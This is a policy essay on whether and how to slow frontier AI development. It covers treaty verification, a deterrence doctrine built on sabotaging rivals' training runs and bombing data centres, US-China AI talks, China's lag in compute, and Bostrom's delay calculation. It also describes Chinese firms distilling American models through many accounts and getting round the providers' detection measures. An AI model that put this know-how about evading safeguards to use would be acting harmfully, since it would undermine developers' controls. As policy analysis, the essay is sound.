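The treaty also shows that catching a violation does not stop it. The United States accused Russia of developing a forbidden missile, Russia denied it, and after years of argument the United States left the treaty in August 2019. Still, the treaty restrained one type of weapon for thirty years, which is a considerable success and much longer than Amodei's year or two.

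### Whether AI is worse placed than earlier weapons

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and concludes that AI is less suited to an international agreement on every one. The paper is a preliminary draft written with AI assistance, and some of its claims hold up better than others.

| Dimension | Dasdan's view of AI | How well it holds |
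|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Extreme, both military and economic | Well |
| Civilian and military use | Inseparable | Well for a ban on military AI alone, less so for a limit on all large training runs |
| Verification | Unobservable, because AI is software | Poorly, because training needs chips and power |
| Reputation | Leaders gain prestige, not shame | Fairly well |
| Entry barriers | Low | Poorly at the frontier, where a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars |
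| Substitutes | None | Partly, since existing models would remain in use |
| Time to prepare | Years, not decades | Well |
| Economic and military motives | Reinforce each other | Well, but this largely repeats the first row |

The comparison also makes nuclear technology look easier to control than it was. Dasdan treats the motives for developing it as almost entirely military, and treats civilian nuclear power as separable from weapons. But the machines that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, which is why the IAEA has to inspect them. Many countries wanted nuclear power badly enough that the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised them access to it.

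Dasdan calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable" because people can copy weights instantly and train models in secret. Copying would defeat a ban on possessing a model, but not a limit on training, which applies to models that don't exist yet. Developers can hide a small training run, but a large one is harder to hide because it needs thousands of chips that only a few factories make.

The same paper later accepts that a worldwide system for tracking chips and data centres "could theoretically enforce development limits", but objects that more efficient methods would gradually let people do the same work on ordinary hardware, as DeepSeek's efficient model of early 2025 suggested. That is a good reason to think a fixed limit will become less effective over time, but the system could still work for some years. Harack and colleagues assumed rapid progress of this kind and still expected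 checks on data centres to become workable.

Neither side thinks that states can yet check a limit on training. For a government deciding today, the remaining disagreement is whether research into how to check one is worth paying for.

Dasdan also cites the war in Ukraine, where both armies went from dozens of drones a month to thousands despite years of talks about regulating weapons. But the two countries were already at war and had no drone agreement to verify. Their experience shows how fast an arms race can go without an agreement, and is weak evidence about whether two states at peace could keep one.

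The paper also predicts that voluntary pauses will not happen or will quickly collapse. Several happened in 2026, but they were short, so they did not disprove the prediction, although a pause that ends on schedule has not really collapsed.

### Deterrence instead of inspection

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different way to restrain rivals in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect a state that sees its rival bidding for AI dominance to sabotage the attempt. The state could begin by spying, then quietly spoil a training run, attack the data centre's computers and finally bomb the building. If both sides know this, neither has much reason to try for dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and says it already describes the great powers' position.

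This approach is appealing because it needs neither trust nor a signed treaty. Each state protects itself, and data centres are large, fragile and hard to hide.

However, each side must be able to tell when the other is making its bid for superintelligence. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold calls this an observability problem. During the Cold War, a missile launch was a distinct event that radar could detect. Progress towards superintelligence may consist of hundreds of small improvements, and the decisive one may be an algorithm that would not show up in satellite images. Harack and colleagues doubt that spying can give a state reliable, continuing knowledge of what happens in all of a rival's data centres. A deterrence policy would depend on such spying, whereas a treaty would oblige the rival to help with monitoring.

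A state might attack a rival after mistaking its ordinary training for a bid for dominance. If each of two states had a 3% chance per year of doing this to the other, the chance of at least one such attack over ten years would be about 46%. The victim might respond to a cyberattack with one of its own, but it might respond to the bombing of a data centre with missiles. Rendall and colleagues note that fear of a sudden shift in power could make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear were unjustified.

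Sabotage may also delay AI development less than its supporters hope, because it destroys machines but not knowledge. If a state expected sabotage, it would spread its chips over many sites or put them underground, which would make its data centres harder to inspect as well as harder to attack.

James Fearon, a political scientist cited by Rendall and colleagues, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. If he is right, a state that fell behind in AI could still deter an invasion, so it would have less reason to bomb data centres and its threats to do so would be less believable.

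Deterrence and inspection can be combined. Fudenberg and Koh describe both *Superintelligence Strategy* and a 2026 plan by the AI Futures Project as ways to sustain cooperation between the United States and China through the threat of sabotage. A treaty needs some response to violations, and this threat could provide it, while inspections would make false alarms less likely. Without inspections, deterrence seems a poor way to slow development in general, since it is meant to stop an extreme bid for power. Both countries could race a long way before either was alarmed enough to attack.

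### Where the United States and China stand

The American and Chinese governments began talking about AI in May 2024, when officials met in Geneva. Little came of the meeting, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026), because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Carnegie Endowment opposes any deal that trades chips for Chinese promises on safety. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but direct talks on AI safety then stopped.

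Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume their countries' talks on AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes this as the end of a two-year freeze. The first round took place in the United States in September, as part of the countries' trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the round and agreed to set up a channel for reporting major AI incidents and to meet again before the end of the year.

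On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly who will staff the incident channel or what will happen after an alert.

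These plans amount to sharing knowledge about risks, which Harack and colleagues think states can already verify within political limits. The plans don't limit anyone's training, but they could bring the two governments' views of the danger closer. Officials who have handled a few incidents together would also have experience to build on if they later wanted inspections.

The most substantial promise so far came at the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By Harack and colleagues' ratings, this is about the hardest promise to verify, so each side will largely have to take the other's word.

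Neither Trump nor Xi has proposed a joint limit on AI development. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The same day, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted AI safety rules and would work together on reasonable ones, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. China's foreign ministry said the country wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, as Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports. Trump's opposition to global regulation makes a UN-led agreement unlikely, so any agreement would probably have to begin between the two countries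 alone.

The United States and China do not use the same name for the technology they are discussing. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed in September to call it "super intelligence". Chinese officials still call it AI. The difference would matter in a treaty, because a limit on AI could cover almost anything, rather than the few future systems that a limit on superintelligence would cover.

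Both governments confirmed 27 November as the date of the second round, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. The report was published before that day, so it cannot show whether the exchange, which was due by November, took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

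## What slowing down would cost, and whether a rival would take the lead

The United States and China have no agreement to limit AI development, so an American government that wanted a slower pace might have to start alone. The strongest objection is that this would give China the lead. It has three premises:

1. Chinese developers would not slow down when American ones did.
2. They would then overtake the Americans.
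3. A Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers the slowdown avoided.

Members of the Trump administration have made this case openly. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, as saying the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." In a May 2025 New York Times interview, Vice President JD Vance asked whether China would pause if America did, and feared that Americans would end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

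Vance and Trump also have objections that don't depend on China. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and promised policies to ensure that AI made workers more productive. Trump objects to global rules that would stifle the technology, though he has said he would accept reasonable ones on safety.

### How far behind China is

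The research organisation Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk thinks this method understates the American lead by about two months, because OpenAI and Anthropic often hold back their best models for months while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out.

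Others see a smaller gap. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that a group of Chinese models launched around the Lunar New Year came within a few percent of the leading American models of the time. A few percent on a benchmark is hard to convert into months, since the last few points may be the hardest to gain. But if the gap were only two or three months, even a mild American slowdown could close it.

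Estimates of China's lag usually measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes this from the time China will need to reach today's American frontier. A Chinese developer that is six months behind but progresses at half the American pace would need 12 months to get there. The second figure is more relevant to the fear of being overtaken, but it is less certain because it is a forecast.

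The United States has a much larger lead in computing power. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at about nine to one. ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* gives a worst-case estimate of ten to one for autumn 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank whose figures ChinaTalk uses, estimates that leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as leading Chinese ones. Lin Junyang of Alibaba put the American advantage at ten to a hundred times, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. The estimates differ partly because some compare countries and others compare companies, and because nobody knows exactly how many chips Chinese firms rent abroad.

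### How followers gain from leaders

China might be expected to be further behind, given how much less computing power it has. IFP calculates from past scaling trends that a sixteenfold advantage in computing power should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that Chinese developers close about 6.5 months of that gap through distillation, or training on the outputs of American models. ChinaTalk suspects that the total help Chinese developers get is a little greater, and concludes that China would trail by 13 to 14 months without it.

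ChinaTalk calls this help "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. Distillation is one form of it. A follower can also read about a rival's methods, steal them, or wait a few months and buy the same training data for a fraction of the price. Epoch AI adds that followers benefit when researchers gossip or move between companies. Knowing that something is possible helps too. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although the developer had published limited information.

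Chinese companies have distilled American models on a large scale. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) cited an Anthropic report that three Chinese firms had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

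American companies now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards. ChinaTalk notes that resellers in China still offer access to Claude through foreign addresses. A model's actions also remain visible when it writes software, and a Chinese developer can test whether the code works.

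Events in late 2026 suggest that the help matters. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, missed its November target for its next flagship model, and one of The Business Times' sources partly blamed the safeguards. A new American rule also restricts the computing power that Chinese firms can rent in overseas data centres. If Moonshot loses that access entirely, it expects to take a year or more between major releases instead of six months. These accounts come from anonymous sources, and Moonshot has denied that its Kimi K3 model owed its performance to distillation.

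Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that losing access to the outputs of American models hurts post-training and so delays updates to existing models. He expects the main effect of losing computing power to come later, because it hurts the large pre-training runs needed for new flagship models.

### If American developers had less compute

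If a law made American developers halve the computing power they use for training, they would fall about five months behind their old schedule, leaving aside improvements in algorithms. This assumes that frontier training compute normally grows fivefold a year, which means it doubles about every five months. IFP's figures imply a smaller setback. If sixteen times the compute, or four doublings, equals 13 months of progress, each doubling equals a little over three months. The delay could be longer if having fewer chips also meant fewer experiments and slower discovery of better methods.

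Suppose the halving sets American developers back five months. Their lead over a China that received no help would fall from 13 or 14 months to 8 or 9. If drafting still closed half the gap, China would be about four months behind instead of seven. If it still closed the full 6.5 months, China would be about two months behind. Drafting could not put China ahead, though, because it works only while there is a leader to follow. ChinaTalk similarly expects compute restrictions to shrink the United States' lead by a good part but not eliminate it.

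A lasting restriction on growth would be more dangerous. If American training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year while China's grew fivefold, the American lead would shrink by five months every year. Even a 13-month lead would disappear in about two and a half years.

Parrack is more optimistic because he compares research speeds. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The American company could then match its counterpart's speed with less than a third of its compute and use the rest for safety, security or serving customers. But Parrack also lists the objection that China might pool its resources when American companies couldn't. Four such Chinese companies together would have slightly more compute than one American company.

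Parrack also suggests that pacing might not slow the United States at all. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and a steadier pace might have avoided them. That is possible, but a slower company can also make mistakes, and it takes longer to make up lost time.

### If American companies released models later

A release delay has a different effect because American companies keep improving their models while Chinese developers wait for something to copy. Suppose an American company finishes a model in month 0. Chinese developers can match it seven months after its release by copying it, or by month 14 on their own, whichever comes first.

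| American company holds the model for | Chinese developers match it in | The public first has a model this good in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | Month 7 | Month 0 |
| 6 months | Month 13 | Month 6 |
| 10 months | Month 14 | Month 10 |
| 18 months | Month 14 | Month 14 |

If American labs delay releases by six months, the gap between released models is still seven months, but China is 13 months behind the models inside American labs. ChinaTalk likewise expects release delays to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it. The example probably exaggerates the benefit, since spies and departing employees can pass on what they know before a model is released.

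The last row shows that one country can do only so much to protect human capacities. Most Chinese companies let anyone download their best models, and 80,000 Hours reports that these models are popular in the United States. If American companies held back a model for 18 months, students could get a Chinese model of the same quality after 14.

### Whether China would overtake

These estimates weaken the first two premises without disproving them. Chinese developers would probably slow somewhat if American ones did, even if their government wanted them to go faster. But the American lead would grow only if Chinese developers lost more time than the Americans gave up by slowing down.

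The Chinese government might also slow its own companies. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* asks whether it will license, lock down or release the first Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking abilities alarmed the White House. If the government fears for its own networks, it has a reason to hold such a model back, but doing so might delay the release without slowing research.

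In a passage Qian quotes, Amodei says democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If the relevant lead is seven months, the year or two he wants for safety work is too long. A lead of 13 or 14 months would allow one year but not two.

Qian doubts that any lead will feel long enough. People in Washington said they would be comfortable slowing down once the United States was further ahead, but none could say how far. They also pointed to Chinese advantages such as talent and electricity. Qian replies that of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, and that cheap power can't replace missing chips. That figure leaves out younger researchers who never went to America, and 80,000 Hours says that more and more top researchers are staying in China. But even a large change in where people work would take years to affect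 frontier AI.

Over a longer period, the American advantage is less secure. China bought about 90 immersion lithography machines a year in 2024 and 2025. These machines print the circuits on advanced chips. *The Lithography Lever* estimates that if China keeps buying them at this rate, it could approach or reach parity in AI chipmaking within a decade. A ten-year moratorium would therefore be much riskier than a six-month pause.

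Export controls could give the US more time. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented overseas chips make up about a fifth of China's compute and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. But the article questions whether the Commerce Department will enforce its new rule. An investor and an executive quoted in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* expect severe pressure in the short term, and the executive thinks the rule may also speed up China's move to its own chips.

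### Whether a Chinese lead would be worse

Anthropic defends the third premise in a paper on two possible futures for 2028. The company argues that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules that govern AI, and that the Chinese Communist Party is the regime most able to use frontier AI to entrench authoritarian rule. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains from restrictions on them, but China's censorship and surveillance are reason enough to take the fear seriously.

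The harm from a Chinese lead would depend on how long it lasted and what it made possible. A Chinese model that topped the rankings for three months would embarrass American companies, but a lead that brought lasting military superiority would be much more serious. An advocate of slowing down also has to show that it would reduce the danger at home. For example, if a slowdown cut the chance of losing control of AI by 5 percentage points but raised the chance of lasting Chinese dominance by 10, it would be worthwhile only if losing control were more than twice as bad as Chinese dominance.

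Most safety rules that governments have considered would not force a country to choose between safety and its lead over rivals. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists requirements such as publishing a safety policy, protecting whistleblowers and testing whether models can help cause mass casualties, and calls them relatively cheap. That is a good reply to politicians who invoke China against every rule, but it does not show that a limit on training would be cheap.

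### The benefits that would arrive later

The economic case against a ban rests on the potential benefits of better AI. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called it a profound mistake. More capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs, raise productivity and lower costs for American families, according to ITIF (2026). In *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (Castro, 2025), its president had already argued for audits and incident monitoring instead. An essay in Persuasion adds that AI that might design a deadly virus might also produce a vaccine against it.

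Even without more capable AI, some of these benefits would come as people made better use of existing models. A delay in AI also need not delay a cure by the same amount. If hospitals can run only a limited number of clinical trials, new drugs may have to wait for one however quickly AI designs them.

The companies would lose revenue too, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese rivals. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. But Asia Society found that four of the six most used models were Chinese in April 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that lets customers choose between models. Customers who can switch easily and care about price may be the first to leave.

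The American Enterprise Institute published *Stop the AI Pause* a week after the open letter of 2023. In it, Orrell, Thierer and Meserole argued that good actors would need AI to block bad ones, and noted that the Soviet Union had developed biological weapons in breach of a treaty. They wanted governments to manage the risks with existing laws and add new tools as new dangers appeared. The treaty the Soviet Union broke had no inspection system, so the example is a reason to distrust treaties that nobody can check, but it is weaker evidence against one with inspectors.

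AEI also opposes the later proposal to ban superintelligence. An article carried by Ground News as *AI Ban Backers Risk Freezing Progress* treats the proposal as a repeat of the 2023 campaign, although the ban would not affect today's chatbots. AEI also hosts the council that wrote "Offloading Ourselves", which raises concerns about what AI does to people but does not call for a halt to AI development. The two positions are compatible if the remedy is to change how people use AI.

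### Bostrom's calculation

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), gives the most ambitious estimate of the harm delay would cause. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die.

He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would keep their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, giving them about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%.

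If people can wait, safety research may lower that risk, but some of them will die in the meantime. Bostrom's formula for the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of catastrophe if people launch now, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it (0.69 for a risk that halves every year). The yearly risk of death is m₀ before a successful launch, or 2.5%, and m₁ afterwards, or about 0.07%. For an initial risk of 20%, the formula gives these results:

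| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 20% |
| 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 10% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1% |

The longest delays are justified when safety work makes moderate progress. If the work achieves almost nothing, waiting only leads to more deaths, and if it achieves a great deal, it is soon finished.

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once developers have the finished system to study. He therefore recommends moving quickly until then and perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A pause now might use up the public's patience before a pause would do the most good.

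The result depends on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people who are already alive, so he doesn't count the loss of future generations as part of the harm of extinction. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he appears to have written that he would not argue that this is the correct view. Anyone who also counts future people would accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction in risk. Häggström, who is 58 and so has more to gain from haste than most people, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

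The medical assumption matters just as much. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never would fall from 97% to 33%. Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Chips that pile up during a pause

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. One is that researchers keep improving chips and algorithms while nobody trains larger models. If the compute available for a training run grew fivefold a year during a two-year pause, the first model afterwards could use 25 times as much as the last one before it. A school that had just adapted to the old model might then face two years of progress in one term. Without a pause, people would have had a model in between to learn from.

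The jump might be smaller than this. Companies would have less reason to buy chips for training if they couldn't use them, though many would still buy them to serve customers. A government could also raise the limit in steps instead of removing it all at once. But each step would prolong the slowdown, and a company with idle chips would have a strong reason to lobby against the delay.

Bostrom's list also includes secret development, an exemption that moves the work into the military, and a temporary pause that becomes permanent. A permanent pause would be a serious loss if AI can do even part of what he hopes.

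### How much delay human capacities could justify

In Bostrom's formula, waiting is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of catastrophe. His wider model also includes quality of life, so it can be used to calculate how much protecting human capacities would have to improve later life to justify a delay. If there were no risk of catastrophe, a year's delay would have to make all later life at least about 2.4% better, or about 0.8% better if successful AI added only 20 years to people's lives.

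For comparison, a year's delay would also break even in the original version if it lowered a small risk of extinction by about 2.4 percentage points. If the risk started at 20% and halved in a year, it would fall by 10 points, about four times as much. Nobody knows whether safety research can halve the risk that quickly, but no study gives a reason to expect a comparable gain from protecting skills.

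To justify a long delay, the gain in quality would also have to last. A person who expected to live for 1,400 years could learn to write essays at 40. Most lost skills can be recovered if somebody can still teach them, and a person can start before the next model is ready. Extinction is permanent, and gradual disempowerment might be too. A long delay is therefore easier to justify to protect a society's ability to govern itself than a pupil's ability to solve fractions.

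Someone who thinks independent judgement is part of a good life may find 2.4% a very small sacrifice for keeping it. That would justify a delay only if the delay preserved people's judgement, and the Chinese case gives some reason to doubt that it would. In the Straits Times' report, the head of an education company said the new chip restrictions had hardly affected firms that build AI into their products, because few of them train their own models. Pupils in China could keep using AI while the country's leading laboratories struggled to build the next generation of models.

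If the only goal is to protect human capacities, delaying a model's release by several months is easier to justify than slowing its training. A delay gives institutions time to prepare before their students and workers can use the model's new abilities, and the United States loses less of its lead. Patients would still lose out if the model could have helped them during the delay. A government could reduce that harm by giving hospitals and medical researchers access before the general public.
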